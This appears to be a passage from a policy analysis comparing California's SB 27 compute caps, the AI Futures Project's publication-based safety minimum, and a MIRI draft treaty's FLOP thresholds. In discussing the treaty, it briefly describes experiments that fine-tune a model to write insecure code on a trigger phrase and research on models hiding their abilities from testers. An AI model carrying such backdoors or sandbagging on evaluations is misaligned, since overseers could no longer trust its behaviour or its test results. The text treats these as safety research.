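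Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of such a regulation, helps to show why mislabelling matters. A company can find computation for safety by taking it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capabilities research pushes them back and gives safety research more time, but customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's baseline, front-loaded safety work paid for by customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk was lower to begin with. Those figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The more useful result is that committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how well the research will work costs little, unless the safety research also advances capabilities. A minimum share that companies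 fill with dual-use projects is that bad case. (The AI Futures Project's own plan would count only transparent safety research, so outsiders could at least see what the label covers.)

The shares are also hard to measure. SB 27 counts arithmetic operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer can choose the method, and assign chips to tasks, so that its research share looks as small as possible. For example, a company might divide its chip time equally between research and customers, but give customers the chips that perform three times as many operations an hour. Research would then use half of the chip time but only a quarter of the operations. Companies with many kinds of chip can do this more easily, which weakens the cap and is unfair to other companies.

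Larsen and Dean have proposed a better method, in which companies log each job with its chip-hours, model, data and user, and auditors check the logs. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but they think that with extra measures auditors could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to enforce a 20% cap. It would be much less useful for enforcing a safety minimum of 10%, because an error of 6 percentage points is more than half of the requirement.

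### Enforcement before anyone can check

Independent verification of the monthly reports would begin on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap and the lag. Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no auditing power of its own until then. During that time, the state would depend on whistleblowers and on what companies chose to report.

Only the Attorney General could enforce the law, which has no criminal penalties. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction and for a fine for each day of each violation. The fine could be up to $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The text also leaves that percentage blank. At $1 million a day, a company that ignored an entire 60-day lag would pay at most $60 million for that violation, which is small for a business that spends over $1 billion a year on research.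 A fine of 0.1% of revenue would come to $50 million a day for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

The Attorney General would presumably bear the burden of proof, as most people who bring civil suits do. He would have to show that a company used the new model's output, that it did so during the lag, and that the improvement was material. For the engineer who wrote her own code, the only evidence might be her own memory. The usual civil standard of "more likely than not" would help, but a good internal log would help much more. The bill would be considerably stronger if a company that kept no adequate log had to prove that its improvement came from somewhere else.

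AB 1, a companion bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in the same session, could fill part of the gap. It would place state-assigned evaluators with large developers and let the emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release, Newsweek reports. An evaluator inside the company could ask about a borderline project while it was under way. Because SB 27's exemption is automatic, there is no permit to revoke, and the power to suspend a model would be the closest thing to revocation in the package.

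### Small models, outside firms and late dates

The AI Futures Project's main objection is that models below 10²⁵ FLOP are exempt from both the lag and the cap, so a company could use a small model for AI research as soon as it was trained. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving so fast that a new small model can already beat the larger, older models that a lag of several months would allow. But if the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as the older estimate had it, a model just under the threshold matches one of only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP from three months before. The loophole will get worse every year in any case, and it is serious now if progress is much faster than that estimate or if leading models are not far above the threshold.

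A company that moved its research to small models might also fall outside the law, since only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. The group recommends removing or revising the FLOP threshold. Removing it would create more work for safety researchers at the covered companies, who train large numbers of small models for experiments. Each model would need its own waiting-period clock and its own entry in the accounts. A lower threshold, say 10²⁴ FLOP, would spare most of those experiments and still cover models that can do useful research.

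Outsourcing is harder to stop. The developer may serve the new model to customers during the lag, so a start-up can use it for AI research on the first day. The start-up's work doesn't count towards the developer's cap, and Lifland and colleagues worry that the developer will end up getting the results. A lag could also cover customers, which elifland and romeo call a "uniform" lag. That would prevent start-ups from using the model early, but outside safety researchers who get access as customers would lose it too, unless they had their own exemption.

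One member of the AI Futures Project thinks there is an even chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the lag is due to start. The other authors expect this later in 2027. Even if the slower forecasts are right, the independent checks due in October 2028 would begin after the period the bill is meant to cover.

### Supporters and doubters

The bill has support from some people inside the companies it would restrict. *RTFB*, a commentary on the bills (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among the supporters. Nanda hopes that Google will back the bills. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes other provisions of SB 27 but worries about limits on the share of computation. Compared with the AI Futures Project, Amodei puts more weight on blocking models that reach dangerous capabilities without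 matching safeguards, and less on caps. His approach would require evidence about each model, which brings back the problem of predicting capabilities. A cap avoids that problem but restricts careful and careless developers equally.

Mowshowitz expects "some very good objections" to the main provisions and says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago, because he feared the state would implement it badly. He now thinks waiting is riskier. He answers the common complaint that regulation protects the leading companies from competitors by saying that SB 27 would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because its limits apply only to companies like them.

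California senators introduced a stricter bill, SB 11, on the same day. It would impose what Mowshowitz calls an outright moratorium. SB 11 is presumably the temporary pause on developing self-improving AI that Focal News attributes to Senator Jerry McNerney. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) also describes that measure as a temporary moratorium. SB 27, by contrast, would let a company keep automating its research with older models, within the cap.

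Congress could make both bills irrelevant. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on developing AI models for three years after it passed. Nobody has formally introduced it yet. If it became law in 2027, California could not enforce a waiting period until 2030.

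## The AI Futures Project's proposal: publication instead of proof

A minimum share of computation for safety, like the one SB 27 would allow California to impose, gives companies a reason to label ordinary research as safety research. The AI Futures Project suggested a way around this four months before the bill. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland and colleagues, August 2026) proposes counting a project towards the minimum if the company publishes the code and results, so nobody would have to prove what the project was for.

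The AI Futures Project wrote the proposal in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI development. The group calls the proposal tentative and credits the idea for the safety minimum to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

### Seventy, twenty-five and five

Under the proposal, a frontier AI company would use at least 70% of its computation to serve outside customers. It would use at least another 25% for published safety research or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. The company could use the remaining 5% as it liked, including to train more capable models. The two minimums therefore cap capabilities research at 5% of the company's computation, although the rules contain no explicit cap.

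This would be a drastic change. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computation in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers and most of the rest on research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Safety work took about 6% of the company's research computation in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical, safety got between 3% and 6% of all Anthropic's computation, and a 25% minimum would at least quadruple that share.

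Safety researchers may not be able to use that much computation. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computation than frontier training, so its share of computation is a poor measure of effort. A company that has set aside more computation for safety than its good safety projects can use will look for something else to run. It could instead donate the surplus, which would also let people who don't profit from its models choose the projects.

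The customer share also needs protection, because a company could sell access to a friendly start-up, have it generate training data, and buy the data back. The proposal would therefore make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on anything they retain from serving customers. Whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this if the penalties were harsh, but Lifland and colleagues would prefer auditors who can look around inside the company much as employees do.

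### Why publish

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research, because a company knows far more about its projects than the regulator does and most projects will probably mix the two. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set out a detailed classification but likewise say that no definition can reliably show whether work will end up improving capabilities. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI.

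If publication is required, an auditor can check whether the code and results are public instead of relying on this judgement. Publication also reduces what a company gains by cheating. Suppose a team uses the safety share to find a way of training models for 20% less. The company would gain an advantage over its competitors if it could keep the method secret, but if it has to publish, it has paid for research that helps them just as much.

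That removes most of the competitive gain, but a company would still have some reason to cheat. More efficient training is useful even when rivals get it too, and it is most useful to the company with the most chips. The company also has to spend the 25% on published work anyway, so it gives up nothing by choosing a project that helps its products over one that doesn't. If publication comes three months after the discovery, the company has the method to itself until then. And if AI agents do the research, the published record may run to millions of lines of code, and rivals would have to find the few that matter, which the company's own engineers would already know.

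Publication is also meant to let more people check the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told a Lawfare podcast in August that the regulators are only a few people, and they may lack expertise or be captured by the companies. If the research is public, outside scientists can argue about whether a method is safe, and anyone can see whether the government treats similar companies differently. He was defending a broader plan in which the United States and China would publish all their AI research. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* supports that plan for a similar reason, summed up in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

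### Starting at 5%

Lifland and colleagues would introduce the safety minimum in stages:

1. The minimum starts at about 5% of a company's computation, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it in effect went to capabilities research.
2. Companies publish the results of everything they run on that share, and all the code except for exceptions approved in advance. The authors' example of an exception is code that would reveal a model's architecture.
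3. A safety researcher who needs to keep more secret can appeal to third-party auditors, who decide case by case. The auditors see the full records, and their instructions are to make sure that any progress in capabilities gets published.
4. The government adjusts the rules until the research produces safety progress without too much capabilities progress, and then raises the minimum to about 25%.

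Five per cent is close to the share Anthropic already seems to use, so the first stage would require little extra computation from a company like that. It would test the publication rule. The AI Futures Project wants a trial soon, with a minimum of 5–20%, because it is least sure of that rule's details.

Ordinary projects don't need protocol approval under this proposal, so they can proceed as quickly as they would under self-declaration. A team needs permission only to keep its work secret, and it bears the burden of proof when it asks. Revocation is harder because the government can't recall a result once the company has published it, though it can still lower the minimum or tighten the exceptions.

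The fourth stage depends on somebody deciding that the trial has worked, and the companies would have reasons to argue that it hadn't. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) would instead tie the rise to a capability level. This would be harder to put off than a review because the trigger is fixed in advance. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score; GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based on a loose analogy with nuclear plants, many of which spend 20–30% of their capital cost on safety. ptd concedes that 25% by a score of 205 would be nowhere near enough.

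### How much spillover the minimum can stand

Publication discourages companies from doing capabilities research on purpose. It does nothing about capability spillover from honest safety research, so the safety share will still contribute something to capabilities. If *F* is the free share of computation, *S* the safety share and *s* the spillover rate, meaning how useful a unit of safety computation is for capabilities compared with a unit spent on them directly, then

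effective capability share = *F* + *s* × *S*.

In their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that spillover from the 25% safety share is worth another 5% of the company's computation. That is a spillover rate of one fifth, so the effective capabilities share is 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 10%, double the capabilities budget, even though the safety research is genuine. Lifland and colleagues note that the result is the same as if companies had to give 90% of their computation to customers and could use the rest as they liked.

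The spillover rate of one fifth is an assumption, and nobody has measured the rate for a whole laboratory. The history of learning from human feedback suggests that a single safety method can have a very large spillover. If the rate were one half, the effective share would be 5 + 0.5 × 25 = 17.5%.

Kokotajlo guessed on the podcast that ten times as much computation makes AI research about three times as fast. The last column of the table uses his guess to convert these shares into speeds for an imaginary company that now spends 64% of its computation on capabilities, the figure in Dean and Larsen's example.

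| Assumed spillover rate | Added by the 25% safety share | Effective capability share | Progress compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 points | 5% | 3.4 times slower |
| one fifth | 5 points | 10% | 2.4 times slower |
| one half | 12.5 points | 17.5% | 1.9 times slower |
| complete | 25 points | 30% | 1.4 times slower |

If the spillover rate is above one fifth, the company gets more capabilities progress from its safety research than from the 5% it may openly spend on capabilities. Whether that defeats the cap depends on how much progress the government meant to allow. Dean and Larsen suggest a cap of 15%, which leaves 10 points for spillover. With 25% spent on safety, spillover uses up those points when the rate reaches 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4. The safety minimum is therefore compatible with a 15% cap at a rate of one fifth but not at one half.

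The effect of safety research also depends on what it replaces. If it replaces serving customers, every percentage point given to safety adds to capabilities progress at any spillover rate above zero. Safety research that replaces capabilities research slows that progress, even if some of it spills over. Suppose customers keep 70% and the safety minimum rises from 5% to 25%. The free share then falls from 25% to 5%, and at a spillover rate of one half, the effective capability share falls from 27.5% to 17.5%. In either case, much of the limit on capabilities progress comes from the customer minimum, which caps all research at 30%.

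Publication makes the sum worse in one respect, because each company can also learn from its rivals' safety research, which the calculation above leaves out. Take five companies of equal size, each with a spillover worth 5 percentage points, and assume that half of what each publishes is new and useful to the others. Each company then has its 5% free share, 5 points from its own safety research and 2.5 points from each of four rivals. The total is 20%, which exceeds the 15% cap even at the AI Futures Project's own modest spillover rate. The AI Futures Project might answer that publication should lower the rate by discouraging dual-use projects, and that ideas already spread quickly between laboratories. Both are plausible, but the spillover rate would have to fall by a third to bring the total in this example back to 15%.

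### Letting auditors judge instead

Lifland and colleagues describe an alternative they consider competitive with publication, in which companies would keep their safety research private. Auditors would check that it really was safety research and estimate how much each company would gain by building any capability insights into its frontier models. The government would then set the minimum based on those gains.

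This would let researchers work on the company's actual systems without disclosing them, let dangerous results stay secret, and keep one company's spillover from reaching its rivals. But it would bring back the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid. It would also add a harder one, because an auditor would have to estimate in March, for example, what an insight will be worth in a model that the company trains in September.

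The closest thing to a trial of such auditing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Auditors with similar access would probably be at least as unsure about the value of a single idea.

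Auditors might also give in to pressure. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects that if auditors have to rule on whether a company's safety argument is convincing, they will make unprincipled decisions and end up approving dangerous work. He is criticizing a different kind of audit, but estimates of spillover would be just as open to dispute, and a company would have more freedom if the estimate were lower. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so a company could cooperate while the findings have little effect on its work and withdraw when an audit threatens to hold up training. Another reader noted that bank examiners have a legal right of entry. An AI auditor would need one too, under both the publication rule and the private one, because even under the publication rule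 someone has to check that the company has published all the work.

Hidden computation would defeat either version. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors have to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no others. A company could publish every line of its safety research and still train a model in a data centre that the auditors don't know about.

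By November, two members of the project, Dean and Larsen, had moved some way towards classification. They would count any work that helps capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. This definition would put most spillover and much alignment research under the cap. For the remaining research, a company would publish a report, perhaps every two weeks, describing about 30 projects chosen at random, weighted by the computation they used. Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capabilities research as one way a company might cheat.

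Even a sample of 30 draws is likely to include a mislabelled project if mislabelling is common. If a tenth of the computation in the non-capabilities category is mislabelled, the chance is 96%. If 2% is mislabelled, the chance is 45% for each report, and it rises quickly over several reports. The weakness is that readers would have to recognise the mislabelling from a description of the project.

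### What publication gives away

Chinese laboratories could also read any methods that American companies publish, and Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months. They therefore propose that the United States publish only its safety research if it acts alone, and publish all research only under an international deal. They add that publishing would do less harm if Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway, which they consider quite possible given the state of American security. Kokotajlo goes further and treats the spread of methods as a benefit, because it stops any one company or country from monopolising powerful AI.

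Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, offers some reassurance about the race by arguing that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computation as China. If both countries learn how to train a model for half the cost, the ratio is still nine to one. But both would reach any given level of capability sooner, and so would everyone else who can read the published research. For people who fear the technology more than the rival, that is the more serious problem, and the AI Futures Project's replies do not remove it. Publication works as a deterrent because rivals benefit from whatever the company finds, and they still benefit when the deterrent fails or the discovery was an accident.

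The publication rule works worst for dangerous-capability research. Suppose evaluators find that a short course of fine-tuning gets a model to help design a pathogen. Publishing the code would let anyone with a similar model do the same. The proposal's appeal process could keep the code secret, but its auditors are told to make sure capabilities progress is published, and this result counts as capabilities progress. The rules would need a separate category for hazardous results, which auditors would read in full and the public would see only in summary. That category would need a limit, say a fifth of the safety share, because companies would otherwise label too much of their research hazardous to avoid publishing it.

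Lifland and colleagues raise another objection to their own proposal. A company that has to publish its safety experiments may avoid running them on its best models and production code, because publication would reveal details of both. Researchers would then study old or artificial systems and might miss problems in new ones. The exceptions for architecture and the appeals to auditors are meant to prevent this, though they weaken the deterrent somewhat. METR's experience suggests that companies would have a strong incentive to keep such research secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could speed up other developers. The same reasoning would justify redacting a large part of the safety research done on any frontier model. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them,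 and a publication rule could at least include the same provision.

Another of the AI Futures Project's options is a deployment lag of perhaps nine months, which would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research. The group would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. One way to prevent abuse of the safety exemption would be to allow safety research only on the published share of computation. Westover and Sheffield are also willing to give up an exemption. They suggest that safety research could count as capabilities research if their definition proves too hard to apply.

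Their simplest option is a temporary pause, in which a company uses all its active computation to serve customers. They would like a safety share during the pause but do not count on one, because of the same difficulty in telling safety research from capabilities research. With no free share, research on the company's chips can advance capabilities only through spillover, and a 25% safety share with a spillover rate of one fifth raises the effective share from zero to 5%. Nobody could use a published improvement to train a frontier model during the pause, but every company and country could use it afterward. Lifland calls such a build-up a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a sudden burst of progress once training resumes.

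## A draft treaty against superintelligence: approval before training

A draft treaty from MIRI is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan the destruction of humanity and succeed. Researchers would need approval before training any model above a modest size. Anyone who happened to discover a much better way to train AI would have to report it to the authorities through a secure channel instead of publishing it. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would let researchers begin safety work without permission and require them to publish it.

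The draft treaty exists in two versions that share much of their wording. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, would put a new UN-style agency in charge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would put the United States and China in charge. Both describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

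| | Website draft | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China, with room for others later |
| Ordinary council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Approval of a mid-sized training run | By the agency; 30 days of silence count as consent | In writing, by American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
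| Training techniques in such a run | No fixed list | Only techniques on an approved list |
| Who learns about the run | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Exemptions | Two-thirds vote of the council | Technical body's decision, which any council member can veto |

### The thresholds

The training limits are the same in both versions:

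- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a run needs a report and approval before it starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Post-training above 10²³ FLOP is also illegal. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act requires notification. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. At the same price per FLOP, a laboratory would need approval for a run costing about $10,000.

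The draft treaty pairs its training thresholds with a limit on hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one a well-funded university laboratory owns, so a university could do all its unregulated training on its own machines.

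MIRI would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure those in advance, and nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard. The separate limit on post-training covers models that already exist. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them free to download. A treaty cannot stop people from using those, but it might stop them from making large changes to them.

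These rules leave more room for safety research than the low ceiling suggests, because researchers could still study, test and lightly fine-tune existing models, including the largest. But the best models available for study would stay roughly as they were when the treaty took effect, and according to MIRI's *New Report*, the halt could last for decades. Researchers could become very good at aligning the models of 2027 without learning whether their methods work on stronger models.

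### How a run gets approval

The website draft sets out the procedure for a mid-sized run in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*:

1. Before the run starts, the country where it will take place sends the agency all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP. Agency staff also get supervised access to the data. If they can't see enough of it, they may refuse the run.
2. The agency may ask for any other documents. It also approves in advance a set of small changes that the researchers may make during training.
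3. If the agency has not replied after 30 days, its silence counts as approval. The agency can extend the period by giving notice, as often as it likes, though a country may appeal against excessive delay.
4. During the run, the agency may monitor the training and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, including the final one.
5. If the agency sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs.

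The 30-day rule allows unlimited extensions, so it only obliges the agency to write periodically. This at least protects researchers whose applications have been overlooked.

The paper keeps the reports, checkpoints and pauses. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the training site, and both must approve in writing. Either may refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline for their decision, and the paper has no rule for what happens if they don't respond.

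The paper also restricts every training run above 10²² FLOP to an approved list of techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist. The list is meant to catch illegal research. If a laboratory's code contains a training method invented after the treaty took effect, somebody must have done the research to invent it. For alignment research, the list is a bigger obstacle than the FLOP ceiling, because a new alignment technique is very often a new training method. A team could develop one on small models, where the list does not apply, and then ask the technical body to add it. But the team would have to make its case using small models alone, because it would need permission to test the method on a larger one.

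Neither version sets a standard of proof for approving a run, though the burden of proof is clearer. AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so a laboratory could not defend itself by proving that it only wanted to study alignment. This is the reverse of the EU AI Act's sole-purpose exclusion. A country with credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, a military strike on the data centre.

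Permission to train can also be lost quickly. The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical staff, can order a pause, and can also lower the thresholds or widen the research restrictions immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change lasts 30 days unless the council confirms it. Article IV does not provide for deleting a model after a pause, so it is unclear what would happen to a half-trained model that had alarmed the inspectors.

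### The exemption for "safety evaluations"

Both drafts allow exemptions, called carve-outs, for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. It can also give smaller runs a presumption of approval, which shifts the burden of proof from the researcher to the inspectors.

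Safety evaluations are an odd example, since they seldom involve training. Neither list of examples includes research on pre-training, which needs an exemption most. An alignment team would have to apply under "other activities" and persuade the Director-General that its project was safe. That is a fair requirement for a self-driving car company, but it is harder to meet for a team that wants to create a deceptive model to study deception.

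In the website draft, an exemption needs a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council, which is ten votes if all 15 members take part. But the council can meet with only ten members present, so seven votes could be enough if the rule means two-thirds of those voting. No country has a veto, so an exemption could pass even if the United States and China both voted against it.

The same council can change the general thresholds by a simple majority of those present and voting. At a meeting of ten, six votes could raise the ceiling for every laboratory, while exempting a single safety project would take at least seven. This is probably unintended. A team with a good case for a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP might find it easier to support a higher ceiling for everyone than to seek an exemption.

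In a council of two, a two-thirds vote would require both members to vote yes. The paper drops the vote and lets the technical body grant the exemption unless a member vetoes it. This is slightly easier for the applicant, since a government with no opinion would not have to vote for it. With three members, a two-thirds rule would let two outvote the third. Under the paper's rule, the new member would also get a veto, so each country that joined the council would make exemptions harder to obtain.

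A treaty can also set exemptions in advance instead of granting them case by case. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows fixed quantities of banned chemicals for research, and the MAGIC proposal would exempt a single international laboratory. A treaty on training could likewise reserve a yearly quantity of computation for alignment research, so the council would not have to decide each time whether such research deserves an exemption at all.

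### Controlled and Banned research

A FLOP ceiling cannot stop people from finding better algorithms, because much of that work takes little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of them took no more than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. That total is a tenth of what the treaty would allow without a report, and no known method could find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

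The treaty therefore also limits research. A division of the technical staff, with a representative from each country, would sort Restricted Research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Countries must monitor Controlled research and let the division review it. They must prevent Banned research, including its funding, teaching and publication. Neither version gives criteria for classifying a project, but researchers may ask the division for a ruling.

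The paper's version restricts much less research than the one in *If Anyone Builds It*. Article VIII of the book's treaty covers any improvement to frontier training methods that makes models more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The paper covers only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification of the treaty. A better training method counts only if it would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation required.

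Neither version mentions interpretability or alignment in its research restrictions, so a project's classification would depend on its likely results. Recording what happens inside a finished model would probably be unrestricted under both versions, because it does not change how anyone trains models. If researchers used those recordings to work out how to train a model for 20% less, the result would be Restricted under the website draft. It might not be under the paper, since a 20% saving is hardly dramatic.

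Alignment research is more likely to be restricted. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment was also a way to get more ability out of a model, so the website draft would almost certainly restrict it, and the paper's version might. Removing dangerous text from training data would probably be allowed under either version because it makes a model less capable.

Some dangerous-capability research could conflict with the paper's concern for verification. The technical body would test models to find out whether AI was advancing despite the ban. Research on teaching models to hide their abilities from testers is valuable for safety, but it would also show anyone violating the ban how to pass those tests.

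A Controlled project might need protocol approval even without a large training run. Scher's list of 28 possible ways to verify research restrictions includes registering plans for Controlled research in advance for review, and reviewing results before publication. Scher deliberately leaves open which research to restrict, so a safety researcher still can't tell from MIRI's work which projects would be restricted.

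### What the paper promises safety research

The paper's conditions for ending the halt include a strong field of alignment research with "a years-long track record" of solving problems. This seems like a reason to give a generous exemption to the people who have to build that record. The website draft lets countries make voluntary contributions to alignment and interpretability research, but the paper's version of the same article leaves this out.

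The most explicit support is in an appendix that describes how the world might reach an agreement in six stages. The first two include funding for international safety research. In Stage Five, after the treaty is in force, the world directs its capacity towards the problems blocking safe superintelligence, probably including alignment. The appendix sets no budget, computation ceiling or approval procedure for this stage, and Scher and colleagues describe the sequence as hypothetical and not a recommendation.

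They also reject the main argument for a broader exemption, Carlsmith's hope that AI systems could do much of the alignment research. They argue that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that building better ones increases the danger. The systems may also be neither aligned nor controllable, in which case nobody should rely on their work. This is a serious argument against training stronger models to do alignment research, but a much weaker one against letting human researchers run supervised experiments above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that dozens of models have already passed.

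### Three experiments

A team could use 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train a separate network that interprets an existing large model. Sixteen H100s can do this in under four days, and the team needs no approval. But both drafts count a large-scale search over settings as a training run, so trying ten different settings could count as one run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, which needs approval. Interpretability researchers routinely run such searches, so the treaty would need to specify when separate small runs count as one large run.

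A team uses 2 × 10²² FLOP to fine-tune an existing model to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, then checks whether other researchers can detect the planted flaw. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is enough to train on about 33 billion tokens, which makes the experiment unusually thorough. The run is below the post-training limit but needs approval.

Under the website draft, the team submits its code and waits up to 30 days, or longer if the agency asks for more time. The team should describe the planted flaw in its application, because otherwise the first checkpoint will show the kind of worrying behaviour that justifies a pause. The paper requires approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors, so both governments would learn how to plant a flaw that is hard to find, which would be of great interest to intelligence agencies.

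The team could avoid all this by using slightly less than half as much data, which would bring the run below 10²² FLOP. Nobody outside the laboratory would then need to know about the run, and the treaty would not require containment for the resulting model, which might be just as dangerous. Although the amount of computation is a reasonable guide to how capable a new model will be, it doesn't reliably show how dangerous a model is when somebody has deliberately made it worse.

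A team that wanted to repeat *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment that filtered text on biological weapons out of the training data, at 150 times the scale would need a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run would take about five weeks on a thousand H100s in a monitored facility. The resulting model would contain less information about weapons than dozens of models that people can already download, but the run would still be illegal without a carve-out.

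Under the website draft, the team needs approval from two-thirds of the council, and under the paper, it needs a favourable decision from the technical body and no veto from either country. In both cases, it has to show that the project is safe before the model exists. The California Chamber of Commerce saw the same catch-22 in SB 1047, but the complaint is much stronger here because a team that can't show this has no other way to go ahead.

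### How a fixed ceiling loosens

If the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a ceiling of *C* FLOP will after *t* years allow as much capability as

*C* × *g*ᵗ

FLOP would buy today. To keep the permitted level of capability constant, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling to *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. It uses 1,324 test results to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, so that models from different years can be compared even if they were never given the same tests.

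*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a lower rate of about 3.2, with a wide 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.75. This estimate is based on how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test has fallen, after allowing for cheaper hardware. A MIRI analysis from December 2025 suggests that "catch-up" progress, the fall in the computation needed to match earlier models, may be as fast as 60-fold a year.

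| Yearly gain | After two years, 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of | Ceiling that would keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| 3.2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²² |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 60 (MIRI, catch-up progress) | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a run just under the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would in two years match a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, well above what GPT-4 took. To prevent that, the ceiling would have to fall 36-fold over those two years. At that rate, it would reach 10²² FLOP, below which the treaty now requires no report, after about two years and seven months.

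Some evidence suggests that low ceilings loosen more slowly as algorithms improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most efficiency gains came from a few changes, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that the gains depended heavily on scale. For very small models, of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations it tested improved efficiency only about eightfold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field over a decade. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses a billion times as much compute as those models, so this finding gives little reason to expect the treaty's ceiling to loosen slowly.

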